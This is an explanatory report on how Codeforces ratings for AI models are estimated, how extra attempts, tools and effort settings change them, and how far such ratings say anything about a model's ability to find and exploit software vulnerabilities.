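# What competitive programming ratings do and do not tell us about AI cyber capability

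## What are contest ratings and AI cyber capability, and why are they compared?

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit. The best-known contest website, Codeforces, holds frequent contests and gives every contestant a rating that rises after a good result and falls after a bad one. Companies that build large language models (the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT) also test their models on Codeforces problems and publish the rating that a person with the same results would have. The highest published rating would place a model among the site's ten best human contestants. AI cyber capability is a model's ability to break into software and computer systems. People compare the two because both depend on reasoning about code, and because a contest rating is a single number that can be compared with human ratings,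 which evidence about hacking rarely provides.

### A Codeforces round

A round usually lasts two to three hours and has five to eight problems, roughly in order of difficulty. A problem statement rarely fills more than a page. It specifies exactly what input the program will receive, what it must print, and how much time and memory it may use, often two seconds and 256 megabytes. The contestant submits code, and the site runs it on hidden tests. The solution fails if it gives a wrong answer or exceeds a limit on any test.

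An easy problem might give a list of 200,000 whole numbers and ask how many pairs add up to a given total. Anyone who can program can write code that tries every pair, but that takes about 20 billion checks, far too many for two seconds. Sorting the list first reduces the work to a few million steps. Most of the sport is finding the faster method and making sure it works for every input the rules allow, including unusual ones such as an empty range, a list of identical numbers, or a sum too large for the variable that holds it.

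A lot of plausible code exceeds the limits. In spring 2023 a user entered nine live rounds with programs written by OpenAI's GPT models. *GPT-4 Rating* (cf_chat_gpt, 2023) reported that six solutions passed in the end, while another nine passed the site's preliminary tests but ran out of time on the full set.

In many Codeforces rounds, a contestant may also read a rival's program and submit an input that makes it fail, which the site calls a "hack". This is closer to security work than the rest of the contest is.

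### What the rating means

A contest rating estimates a competitor's skill from their results against other competitors. After each round, Codeforces compares each competitor's actual rank with the rank expected from the ratings, then adjusts the ratings. The expected ranks are based on the Elo model, which comes from chess and assumes that the chance of one competitor beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Competitors with equal ratings have even odds, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated competitor odds of about ten to one in their favor.

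Problems also have difficulty ratings on the same scale. A problem's rating is set so that a competitor with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. A competitor rated 2000 should solve about half of the problems rated 2000, most of those rated 1600 and few of those rated 2400.

These ratings are relative to the rating pool, the set of human competitors whose results determine what each number means, rather than measured in a fixed unit. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that tracks model scores, puts a novice at about 800 and the top human at about 3800. Strong amateurs are rated far below the top. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a rating of 1807 was better than 93% of competitors. A snapshot of the contest site's ranking, shown next to a post called *Deepseek Threat?*, lists the user Benq first with 3792 and tourist, for many years the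 most famous name in the sport, sixth with 3470.

A model usually has no contest history, so its developer has to estimate its rating by running it on past problems and comparing its results with those of the human contestants. OpenAI did this in 2024 by simulating Codeforces contests and allowing ten submissions.

### From 392 to 3471

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its published results included a Codeforces rating of 392. The Codeforces user hxu10 (2023) pointed out that day that this was the only test in OpenAI's chart on which the model scored in the bottom 5% of people. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers.

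The highest rating published by late 2026 is 3471, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reported in September for its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That is a rise of 3,079 points in three and a half years, and one point more than tourist has in the snapshot above. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a February 2026 rating of 3455 for the model of that name, which reached it without tools, as dhuamanilu (2026) noted on Codeforces.

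The best published rating may not belong to the best contest programmer among AI models, because some strong models have no published rating to compare. DeepSeek's comparison has no Codeforces figure for Anthropic's Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which beat DeepSeek's model on some of the harder agent tests in the same table. The evaluation protocol, which covers the problem set, number of attempts, tools, treatment of time and scoring formula, can also change a rating substantially. The cf_chat_gpt account, which averaged four or five retries per problem, reached a maximum of 797 in live rounds, about twice OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4. DeepSeek describes its Codeforces test only as an internal benchmark.

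Still, generous scoring does not explain the whole rise. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the world championship for secondary-school students, during the event. The system worked under the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The problems were new, and nobody had to convert the result into a rating. The system was built for this one competition and is not DeepSeek's, so its score does not confirm the figure of 3471, but it does make contest skill at the top human level easy to believe.

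### Vulnerabilities, exploits and attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not allow. Take a server that stores photographs and reserves 64 bytes of memory for each file name, without ever checking that the name fits. A longer name spills over into whatever lies next to it. Cyber capability begins with noticing something like this, and it has three parts:

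- Finding a vulnerability means locating a flaw in a program that an outsider could misuse.
- Turning it into an exploit means producing an input or program that gives the flaw a real effect, such as running an attacker's code.
- Carrying out an attack of many steps means combining exploits, stolen passwords and ordinary commands to get from a first foothold to a goal elsewhere in a network.

For the photograph server, an exploit would be a file name whose excess bytes overwrite the address of the next instruction, giving the attacker control. Writing that exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw, because modern systems randomize the layout of memory and have other defences against this technique. An attacker who controls the photograph server may still have to get through several other machines to reach the company's payroll.

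Researchers tend to study the parts separately. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) covers exploits for flaws that already have a CVE number, meaning an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and leaves out the discovery of new ones. A single model's scores on different parts can differ widely. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce an already disclosed vulnerability, and 15.3% on ExploitGym, which tests exploitation.

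Security has its own contests. In a capture the flag (CTF) event, solvers break into prepared systems to recover a secret string, the "flag", which proves they got in. The organisers have planted a way in, so a solver knows one exists. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. Developers and researchers use both to test models.

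There is no longer any dispute that language models can hack. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that they have gone from labelling snippets of code as safe or unsafe to finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities in production software. It is still an open question how much a model's contest rating improves an estimate of how well it can hack.

### The case for reading one from the other

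People infer cyber capability from contest ratings because contest programming and hacking both require exact reasoning about what code will do, especially on inputs its author did not think of. A contestant looks for cases such as a list of length one or a sum that overflows its variable, because hidden tests will contain them. A security researcher looks for the same cases in someone else's program, where the overflow may itself be the vulnerability. By this reasoning, a model that is better at this than nearly all human programmers may well be a strong hacker too, or be close to becoming one.

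*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for vulnerability discovery, lends this comparison some support. It treats discovery as a combination of abilities: an agent has to understand source code, work out what constraints an input must meet, construct such inputs, run them, and correct its approach from the feedback. A good contest programmer does something like each of these while testing a solution. But the resemblance is between descriptions of the two tasks, and a web browser's source code is far harder to understand than a contest program of a hundred lines.

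Explicit published claims that a high contest rating implies hacking ability are hard to find. Published sources usually treat contests as evidence of reasoning in general. Ginsburg calls competitive programming a key test of language model reasoning. DeepSeek lists Codeforces under reasoning, beside mathematics and science questions, and Google includes its model's contest rating in a list of academic benchmarks before discussing the model's uses in engineering. A reader who assumes that reasoning is a single, general ability could then infer that the model is also good at hacking.

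Contest programmers have disagreed about what a high rating would show. In the 2023 post about GPT-4, hxu10 argued that a model able to beat tourist would have beaten "the whole education system", since it could then cheat in any online exam. In the most popular reply, a commenter argued that contests teach deeper thinking than ordinary exams or job interviews can test. Another commenter doubted that working programmers often need such algorithms. One guess in the thread was that the first model to reach a rating of 2000 or 3000 would probably be trained specifically for contests. This matters for hacking because such a specialist could have a superb rating and little skill at anything else. Among later systems, Ginsburg's olympiad system is a specialist trained on 22,000 curated contest problems, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a general model that also does office work and reads charts.

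The explicit warnings against reading too much into a score concern other tests. When its o1 model beat human experts on a set of science questions, OpenAI cautioned that this showed only greater proficiency at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". The same reasoning applies to contests. Developers also test cyber capability separately, which is another reason not to treat a rating as a security test. DeepSeek reports three cyber tests under their own heading. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes a private, purpose-built set of 12 exploitation challenges. That model and three other open models each completed only one or two. These models are weaker than the leaders of late 2026, but their coding ability was evidently not enough to complete most of the challenges.

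Developers can test hacking directly, but the evidence is hard to collect and compare, which makes a contest rating tempting because it is a ready-made number on a human scale. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* points out that success on publicly known vulnerabilities can reflect a model's earlier exposure to them. It also found that smaller models can still make valuable finds when given suitable tools and context. A security score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, the software around it that lets it run commands and work in many steps.

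### Three separate claims

"A high contest rating means a dangerous hacker" runs together three claims that can be true or false independently:

1. A model's contest rating measures its skill at programming contests.
2. Models with higher contest ratings are generally better at security work.
3. Skill at contests makes a model better at security work.

People have doubted that ratings measure contest skill since AI models first received high ones. When OpenAI announced a rating for its o3 model in December 2024, raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, was unsure how to interpret it because so little about the calculation was public. Extra attempts, contamination (the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data), or changes in the pool of human contestants could each inflate a model's rating without the model having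 become a better contest programmer.

One could check whether contest ratings go with security skill by ranking many models on both kinds of test and comparing the rankings. Similar rankings would not show that contest skill leads to security skill, because models trained with more computing power and better data improve at almost everything at once, including bar exams. Researchers use the term "general capability factor" for the part of models' scores that rises and falls together across many benchmarks. Contest ratings and hacking scores could both follow that factor and have no further connection.

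To test the causal claim, someone would have to train a model further on only contest problems and measure its performance on security tasks before and after. Contest training might help a great deal even though ratings predict hacking ability poorly across models from different developers. Differences in how much security training developers add, or in how firmly their models refuse such tasks, could explain the poor prediction.

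Which claim matters depends on the user. A government office that wants early warning of dangerous models can use a reliable correlation, whatever its cause. A developer who wants to know whether another round of contest training will also make a model better at hacking needs the causal claim, because the correlation doesn't answer that question.

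## How is a contest rating calculated for an AI model?

Nearly every published Codeforces rating of an AI model, including DeepSeek's 3471, is an estimate based on past problems, and developers calculate these estimates in different ways. Live results are rare. The cf_chat_gpt account got its rating from real rounds. Ginsburg's system competed live in the 2026 olympiad, which awards points and medals but not ratings.

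### The formulas behind Codeforces ratings

Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, introduced the site's ratings in 2010 and described them as very close to Elo. If competitors A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, gives A a chance of about 0.76.

A round has hundreds or thousands of contestants, so the site also needs to know what rank to expect from each of them. Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, calculates this as 1 plus the sum of the chances that each rival finishes ahead. For a competitor rated $r$ who faces $n$ rivals with ratings $R_1$ to $R_n$, the expected rank is

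$$E(r) = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+10^{(r-R_i)/400}}$$

The formula for expected rank adds 1 because a competitor with nobody ahead is in first place. Before one round in 2015, tourist was rated 3503 and had an expected rank of about 1.7, while Petr was rated 3029 and had an expected rank of about 10.7.

To estimate a model's rating, a developer runs this formula backwards, starting from the rank and searching for the rating that fits it. Suppose four people rated 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800 enter a contest, and the model's results would put it second. Its expected rank should then be 2, so the four chances must sum to 1. At a rating of 2400 they sum to about 1.5, which is too many rivals ahead. At 2800 they sum to only 0.6. The answer lies between the two, at about 2615:

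| Rival's rating | Chance of finishing ahead of a model rated 2615 |
|---|---|
| 2800 | 0.744 |
| 2400 | 0.225 |
| 2000 | 0.028 |
| 1600 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 1.000 |

The 1 is easy to lose. The paper on CodeElo, a benchmark from 2025, prints the equation without it, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, repeat that version. Mirzayanov's own post had the same gap until he corrected it in November 2015. In the example, leaving out the 1 would make the chances sum to 2 and lower the model's rating from 2615 to 2200. In a contest with thousands of people, one place in the middle of the standings makes almost no difference, but near the top, where the best models now finish, it can matter a great deal. (A misprint in a paper doesn't mean that the authors' code has the same mistake.)

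After each contest, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of a person's expected and actual ranks (the square root of their product), finds the rating at which someone would be expected to finish at that rank, and moves the person's rating halfway towards it. A small correction then keeps ratings from drifting upwards. According to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), the system includes ad hoc heuristics and has no Bayesian justification, meaning that nobody has derived it from explicit assumptions about probability.

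These steps make a person's rating move slowly. If someone rated 2200 came second against the same four rivals, their expected rank would have been 3, the geometric mean of the two ranks would be about 2.45, and the rating that gives that expected rank would be about 2425. Their new rating would be about 2312 before the correction, while a model with the same result would get 2615. *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System* (rng_58, 2017) estimates that about 25% of a person's new rating comes from the latest contest. Someone who kept coming second in such contests would eventually approach 2615 too, so the model's estimate is not unfairly high, though it depends entirely on which contests the developer chose.

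### From contest ranks to a rating

CodeElo uses the expected-rank formula directly:

1. Give the model the problems from a past contest and judge its programs.
2. Add up its score under the contest's rules, including penalties for wrong submissions.
3. Insert the model into the human standings and read off its rank.
4. Find the rating whose expected rank equals that rank, using the ratings that the human contestants had before the contest.
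5. Repeat this for other contests and average the ratings.

Other researchers have adopted much the same procedure. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for contest programming, removes people without a rating from the standings before step 3, and calls the result an estimate rather than an official account rating. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies the procedure to 51 contests from January to July 2025. The published average does not show how widely results varied between rounds. One of its models performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing.

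Solving a single problem can change a model's rating by more than 1,000 points. Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek v3.1 more than once on the same Codeforces contest in Division 1, the division for experts. It solved one problem in one run and none in another, and the two ratings were 1,348 points apart. One bug can put the model behind hundreds of people at once, so a contest with a thousand human contestants provides much less information than a thousand separate matches would.

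In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) simulated 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024 and estimated the model's rating by maximum likelihood. This method treats a contest as a set of matches between the model and each human contestant. For any candidate rating, the Elo formula gives the probability of each match's result, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set. The estimate is the rating with the highest likelihood. OpenAI also averaged the results so that contests with more participants did not count for more.

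For a single contest, OpenAI's method gives the same rating as CodeElo's method with the 1 restored, because the likelihood is highest when the expected number of rivals ahead of the model equals the actual number, which is the expected-rank equation. The two methods differ in how they combine contests. Suppose a model comes first in one contest and third in another, each time against the four rivals in the example. Third place gives a rating of 2200. First place gives no finite rating, because the rivals' chances of beating the model would have to sum to zero, so CodeElo's method can't produce an average without some extra rule. OpenAI's method needs only the average number of rivals ahead, which is one, and gives a rating of 2615.

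Codeforces awards more points for quicker solutions, so to place a model in the standings, OpenAI also had to decide how fast the model had been. For each problem the model solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI then checked the rating calculation on human contestants and found that it reproduced their known ratings.

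DeepSeek borrowed from both methods for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a test with 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests between May and November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem. DeepSeek drew ten of these at random, in random order, and treated them as the model's submissions. It scored them with OpenAI's median rule, turned the total score into a rank and the rank into a rating, and took the average over all possible draws. The final rating is the average over the 14 contests.

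DeepSeek judged the programs with tests built by domain experts, whereas OpenAI ran the complete set of tests for each problem and checked its grading against the official site. If DeepSeek's tests are weaker than the official ones, some wrong programs will have passed. DeepSeek has described the evaluation behind V4.1-Flash's rating of 3471 only as internal, so the account of V4 is the best available guide to how that rating was calculated.

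### From solved problems to a rating

A rating can also come from problem ratings alone, without any standings. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the benchmark whose scores Codesota tracks, treats each problem as an opponent. If problem $i$ has the problem rating $d_i$, the chance that a model rated $r$ solves it is

$$\pi_i(r) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(d_i-r)/400}}$$

The model's rating is the value of $r$ that maximizes

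$$\sum_{\text{solved}} \ln \pi_i(r) \; + \sum_{\text{failed}} \ln\bigl(1-\pi_i(r)\bigr) \; - \; \frac{(r-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

The first sum covers the problems the model solved, and the second covers those it failed. Their total is larger for ratings that make the observed results more likely. The last term is a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped initial guess with center $m$ and spread $s$. It pulls the estimate towards $m$, most strongly when there are few problems. Without it, a model that solved every problem would have an infinite rating.

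This method corrects for problem difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use "two pointers", a simple technique for scanning a list, but only 37% of those that need a segment tree, a more elaborate data structure. The segment tree problems were much harder, with an average rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for two pointers. After the correction, the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923), even though it solved a smaller share of the segment tree problems.

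The same formula gives a margin of error. Without the prior, a rating estimated from 100 problems exactly at the model's level would have a standard deviation of about 35 points. Problems far above or below that level are less informative because their results are nearly certain in advance.

Google tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on 222 problems from Codeforces contests between April and October 2025, with one attempt at each. It used only problems rated above 1500 on clist.by, a separate website that publishes its own problem ratings. Google did not give the formula it used to turn these results into a rating of 3455. It may have used something like *LiveCodeBench Pro*'s method, since this test produces passes and failures rather than places in a contest. In that case, the rating would depend mainly on the hardest problems. A model rated 3455 should solve a problem rated 2500 about 99.6% of the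 time, so solving one barely helps determine whether its rating should be 3300 or 3500.

### One number for many skills

All of these methods assume that skill has one dimension, so a model's chance of solving a problem depends only on the gap between its rating and the problem's. Under that assumption, OpenAI's o3, rated 2724, should have solved about 98% of problems rated 2000 and about 27% of problems rated 2900.

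OpenAI published results for individual problems, and some differ greatly from these predictions. It sampled 1,162 programs from o3 for each problem. Only one program was correct on a problem rated 2000, while 690 were correct on a problem rated 2900. With ten random attempts, o3 would have had about a 1% chance of solving the lower-rated problem and would almost always have solved the higher-rated one. These are extreme cases, and o3 solved nearly all of the problems rated below 1500. But on harder problems, its success only loosely matched how difficult humans found them.

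*LiveCodeBench Pro* found that performance varied more by topic for models than for human contestants. Most of the models it tested had ratings below 1500 on game theory and other topics where the solution depends on spotting one unusual idea. o4-mini-high had an overall rating of 2116, but only about 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge.

A model's rating therefore depends on the mix of problems in the test. Zheng and colleagues gave Kimi K2 a rating of 2388.5 in Division 1 and 1500.5 in Division 4. *LiveCodeBench Pro* found the opposite pattern for most of its models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a rating of 1834 in Division 3 and 1402 in Division 1. The two studies used different models and calculations, so it is hard to say why they disagree. No standard correction makes a rating from easy contests comparable with one from hard contests.

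One of the weak topics is "case work", where a program must handle many different situations correctly. Every model in *LiveCodeBench Pro* struggled with it, often because they missed edge cases. This bears directly on security, which also requires searching for overlooked inputs. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better at case work. An overall rating would not show whether they are, because a model can make up for weak case work by doing well on data structures and combinatorics.

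### Human results as a measuring stick

The methods that use ranks also assume that each rival's earlier rating matches their strength on the day, which may not be true if the rival has secret help. Codeforces has banned AI tools in rated rounds since September 14, 2024, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI use among competitive programmers, reports that the site cannot verify compliance and does not enforce the rule.

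If the person rated 1600 in the worked example used a strong AI model and finished ahead of the model under test, the calculation would treat this as a loss to a weak player. The tested model would drop from second to third, and its rating would drop from 2615 to 2200. In a large contest, one such person would have a tiny effect, but many could noticeably lower the estimate. It is unclear how many there are. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also suggests that AI may be less useful during contests than in practice, since people who rely on it without the skill to compete tend to lose rating.

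*LiveCodeBench Pro*'s method avoids direct comparison with rivals, but it assumes that problems that are hard for people are equally hard for a model. Codeforces calculates problem ratings only from results during contests, so the ratings reflect human time pressure and choices as well as the difficulty of the solution. A long problem statement, for example, might put people off but would hardly hinder a language model. One user who commented on the announcement of these ratings thought a problem rated 2500 deserved about 1500, and said few people had solved it because the statement was long and nobody wanted to read it.

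A problem's rating also depends on who takes part in the contest. In *Setting problem difficulties*, tem_shett (2020) complained about a 2600 rating for a problem in a Division 3 round where strong unofficial contestants had finished the entire set in about an hour. In *How did codeforces calculate the difficulty of the problems*, Remosk (2023) pointed to a problem rated only 2700 although just three people had solved it. One of the three was rated about 2000, and Remosk thought this was far below the solver's real level and might explain the problem's low rating.

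OpenAI's results contain a similar oddity. The last problem of a December 2023 round is rated 1900, although the one before it is rated 3500. None of o3's 1,162 programs solved the last problem. Codeforces rounds usually put the hardest problems at the end, so a faulty rating probably explains the result. *LiveCodeBench Pro*'s formula would still count it as a failure on a fairly easy problem.

Even an accurate problem rating gives only the contestant rating at which people have a 50% chance of solving the problem. The Elo formula also fixes how quickly that chance rises for stronger contestants. Another Codeforces user, greateric, proposed an index of how far real problems depart from the formula's curve. A problem that depends on one trick might have a flatter curve, because some weaker contestants see the trick and some stronger ones miss it. The curve for AI models may differ from both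 the formula's curve and the one for people.

### Why the published ratings do not form one ranking

DeepSeek-R1 has had at least three ratings. According to Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's initial release reported a rating of 2029, and a later report gave 1530 for the same version. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gave it 1442. OpenAI reported 2719 for o4-mini, while *LiveCodeBench Pro* gave o4-mini-high 2116, with fewer attempts and no tools. All of these ratings are on the Codeforces scale, but they measure different things. One may estimate how high a model would rank with ten submissions per problem, and another how difficult a problem it can solve on the first try.

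No simple formula converts a rating from one method to another, because the difference between methods depends on the model. A model that often solves a problem on its third attempt gains more from a method that allows ten attempts than a model that either succeeds on its first attempt or never does. Changing the topics or divisions also helps some models and hurts others. A ranking that mixes methods can therefore put two models in the wrong order even when every developer has calculated its rating correctly.

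Ratings from a single test are easier to compare. DeepSeek lists V4-Pro-Max at 3206, GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052 in one table, presumably from the same internal benchmark. Small gaps, such as the 38 points between V4-Pro-Max and GPT-5.4, could still easily be chance. When Zheng and colleagues ran five models three times on the same eight contests, the mean rating varied by 29 points for the most consistent model and 349 for the least consistent.

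DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 16-point lead over Gemini 3 Deep Think is even weaker evidence, because the two ratings come from different developers and different tests. The rise of more than 3,000 points since GPT-4 is stronger evidence, because it is much larger than the gap of about 600 points between different sources' ratings of the same model, as seen with DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

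## How much do extra attempts, tools and speed add to a rating?

Extra attempts, tools and speed can each change a model's rating by hundreds of points. In published tests, allowing ten attempts per problem instead of one added 541 points for one model, and access to a terminal changed ratings by −115 to +286 points. Assuming that a model answers instantly may add 200 to 300 points. Thinking time can have an even larger effect. These figures come from different models, so they can't be added together.

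### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

OpenAI's o3 wrote 1,162 programs for Codeforces problem 1943C, which is rated 2300, and 160 of them were correct, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The chance $p$ that a single attempt is correct is therefore about 0.14. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 77%.

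Extra attempts help most on problems that a model solves occasionally. If $p is only 0.1%, ten attempts raise the chance of success to just 1%. The formula also has to be applied to each problem separately. Across the 102 problems in OpenAI's test, a single o3 program was correct 45% of the time on average. Applying the formula to each problem shows that ten random attempts would solve about 62 problems, compared with 46 for a single attempt. Using the 45% average instead would suggest that ten attempts solve nearly all of them, which is too high because o3 almost never solved the hardest ones.

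Ten attempts per problem can do little for a weak model. GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem when OpenAI measured its rating at 392. The model under test still solved nothing in roughly half of the simulated contests, and each of those counted as a rating of zero. GPT-4's best result in a single contest was about 1300.

Extra attempts can add a lot to a stronger model's rating. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gave o4-mini, at medium effort, a rating of 1793 with one attempt and 2334 with ten. Game theory, greedy algorithms and case work were among the topics where the model improved most. A model can often solve these problems by guessing a rule without proving it, and ten attempts allow ten guesses. Even so, o4-mini solved none of the problems rated above 3000.

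Human contestants may also resubmit, though they lose points for each failed submission, so allowing a model ten submissions is not unfair in itself. DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early contest system with an estimated rating of 1238, needed an average of only 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). But AlphaCode selected its submissions from as many as a million candidate programs, whereas a human contestant usually submits nearly every program they finish.

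### Choosing what to submit

On problem 1916E, only 6 of o3's 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. OpenAI counted the problem as solved because o3 used a learned scoring function to rank its programs, and the first one it submitted was correct.

OpenAI's results for individual problems make it possible to calculate how much this ranking added:

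| Programs submitted for each problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One at random | about 46 |
| Ten at random | about 62 |
| Only the top-ranked program | 62 |
| Up to ten, in ranked order | 73 |
| Every program | 79 |

Submitting only the top-ranked program would have solved about as many problems as ten random attempts. So a developer could truthfully report "one submission per problem" for a model that had written more than a thousand programs.

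OpenAI measured the effect of selection on a rating with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its Codeforces rating was 1807 without selection. Discarding programs that failed the public tests, the examples that come with a problem, raised the rating to 2092. The full selection strategy raised it to 2214. For the olympiad, that strategy worked as follows:

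1. The model wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and other programs that checked whether those inputs were valid.
2. The system ran every candidate solution on the inputs and grouped the candidates that gave identical outputs.
3. It scored each group with a learned function and lowered the score for failed tests.
4. It submitted a program from the best group, then lowered that group's score so that it would not keep submitting programs that behaved the same way.

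In the live olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The system had already written good enough programs but hadn't selected them. A person hunting for bugs has no such submission limit, so the higher score may be more relevant to that work.

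o3 needed much less help with selection. OpenAI tested it on the same olympiad problems afterwards, generated 1,024 programs for each, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. It scored 395.64. o3 had also learned to check its own work: it often wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one.

Selection can also make results worse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 problems from AtCoder, another contest site. A single attempt at each problem gave 419 correct submissions out of 500. When each model read its own three programs and picked one, the total fell to 376. Choosing among the same programs by their results on the public examples raised it to 453. Many of the losses occurred because a model did not return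 a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have made 61 more submissions correct.

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound, which a model reaches only if it can always recognize a correct program among its $k$ candidates. In a contest that allows ten submissions, the judge can check up to ten programs for the model. If the model generates more than ten, it or its scaffold has to choose which ones to submit.

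Feedback between submissions can also help. At the informatics olympiad, contestants learn how many points each submission earned on each part of a problem. Ginsburg describes a small model that scored 291 on the 2025 problems when it wrote one program per problem. It scored 468 after five rounds of writing up to 200 programs, submitting ten, and using the results to guide the next round. A larger model trailed the small one after the first round, 344 to 361, but finished ahead, 502 to 468.

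For the live run in 2026, Ginsburg's team compressed the model so that it could make more attempts. Compression made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The system beat the best human, but it used up to 760 GPUs at once, and Ginsburg acknowledges that the two did not have equal resources. The win is also weak evidence of how well a single copy of the model would perform on ordinary hardware.

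### Thinking for longer

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it can add more to a rating than allowing ten attempts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, without tools, was rated 1595 on low effort, 2205 on medium and 2463 on high.

The setting still matters near the top of the scale. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the following ratings for the company's two V4 models:

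| Model | High effort | Max effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 2816 | 3052 | 236 |
| V4-Pro | 2919 | 3206 | 287 |

Max mode allowed 384,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 128,000 in High mode. DeepSeek also penalized long answers less when it trained Max mode. The smaller V4-Flash on Max had a higher rating than V4-Pro on High.

Effort settings also complicate comparisons between companies. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro on "Max" with GPT-5.4 on "xHigh" and Gemini 3.1 Pro on "High". These are product labels that don't correspond to a common amount of computation. V4-Pro led GPT-5.4 by 38 points, much less than the 287 points it gained from a change in its own effort setting.

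The extra thinking did not help equally with other work. Moving from High to Max raised V4-Flash's score by only 0.3 percentage points on Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line, and by 0.4 on a test of fixing real software bugs. V4-Pro improved more on the command-line test, from 63.3% to 67.9%. A contest rating at maximum effort may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same effort would help with practical computer work.

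### Running code before submitting

A model that can run code can do what human contestants do on their own computers. *LiveCodeBench Pro* describes three main uses:

- The model can compile its program and run the examples, which catches simple mistakes.
- It can write a slow but reliable solution and compare the two programs on thousands of small random inputs, which exposes rare bugs.
- It can solve small cases by brute force and look for a pattern that suggests the general method.

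Comparing a program with a simpler one on random inputs is also a common way to look for bugs in real software, so tool use in contests overlaps somewhat with security work.

The best-known estimate of what tools add is indirect. *LiveCodeBench Pro* rated o4-mini-high at 2116 with one attempt and no tools, while OpenAI reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal. With ten attempts at medium effort, o4-mini reached 2334, still nearly 400 points below OpenAI's figure. *LiveCodeBench Pro* conjectured that tools explained most of that remaining gap. But the two ratings also used different problems and formulas, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* tested the high setting with at most three attempts, partly because each full pass cost about $200. The remaining gap is better read as the combined effect of all these differences, including tools.

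OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models with and without a terminal on the same set of problems, which gives a much cleaner comparison:

| Model and effort | No terminal | Terminal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 1595 | 1653 | +58 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 2205 | 2365 | +160 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 2463 | 2622 | +159 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 1366 | 1251 | −115 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 1998 | 2064 | +66 |
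| gpt-oss-20b, high | 2230 | 2516 | +286 |

None of these gains is close to 400 points. At low effort, the small model did worse with a terminal than without one, possibly because it spent too much of its short reasoning on operating the tool.

A compact NVIDIA model gained even less. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a rating of 2320 without tools and 2345 when the model could run Python up to 100 times per problem. Yet on one set of medium-difficulty problems from *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the same tool raised its success rate from 27.6% to 36.8%. The benefit of a tool depends on the problems in the test and on how well the developer has trained the model to use it. Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455 without tools also suggests that the best models don't need one.

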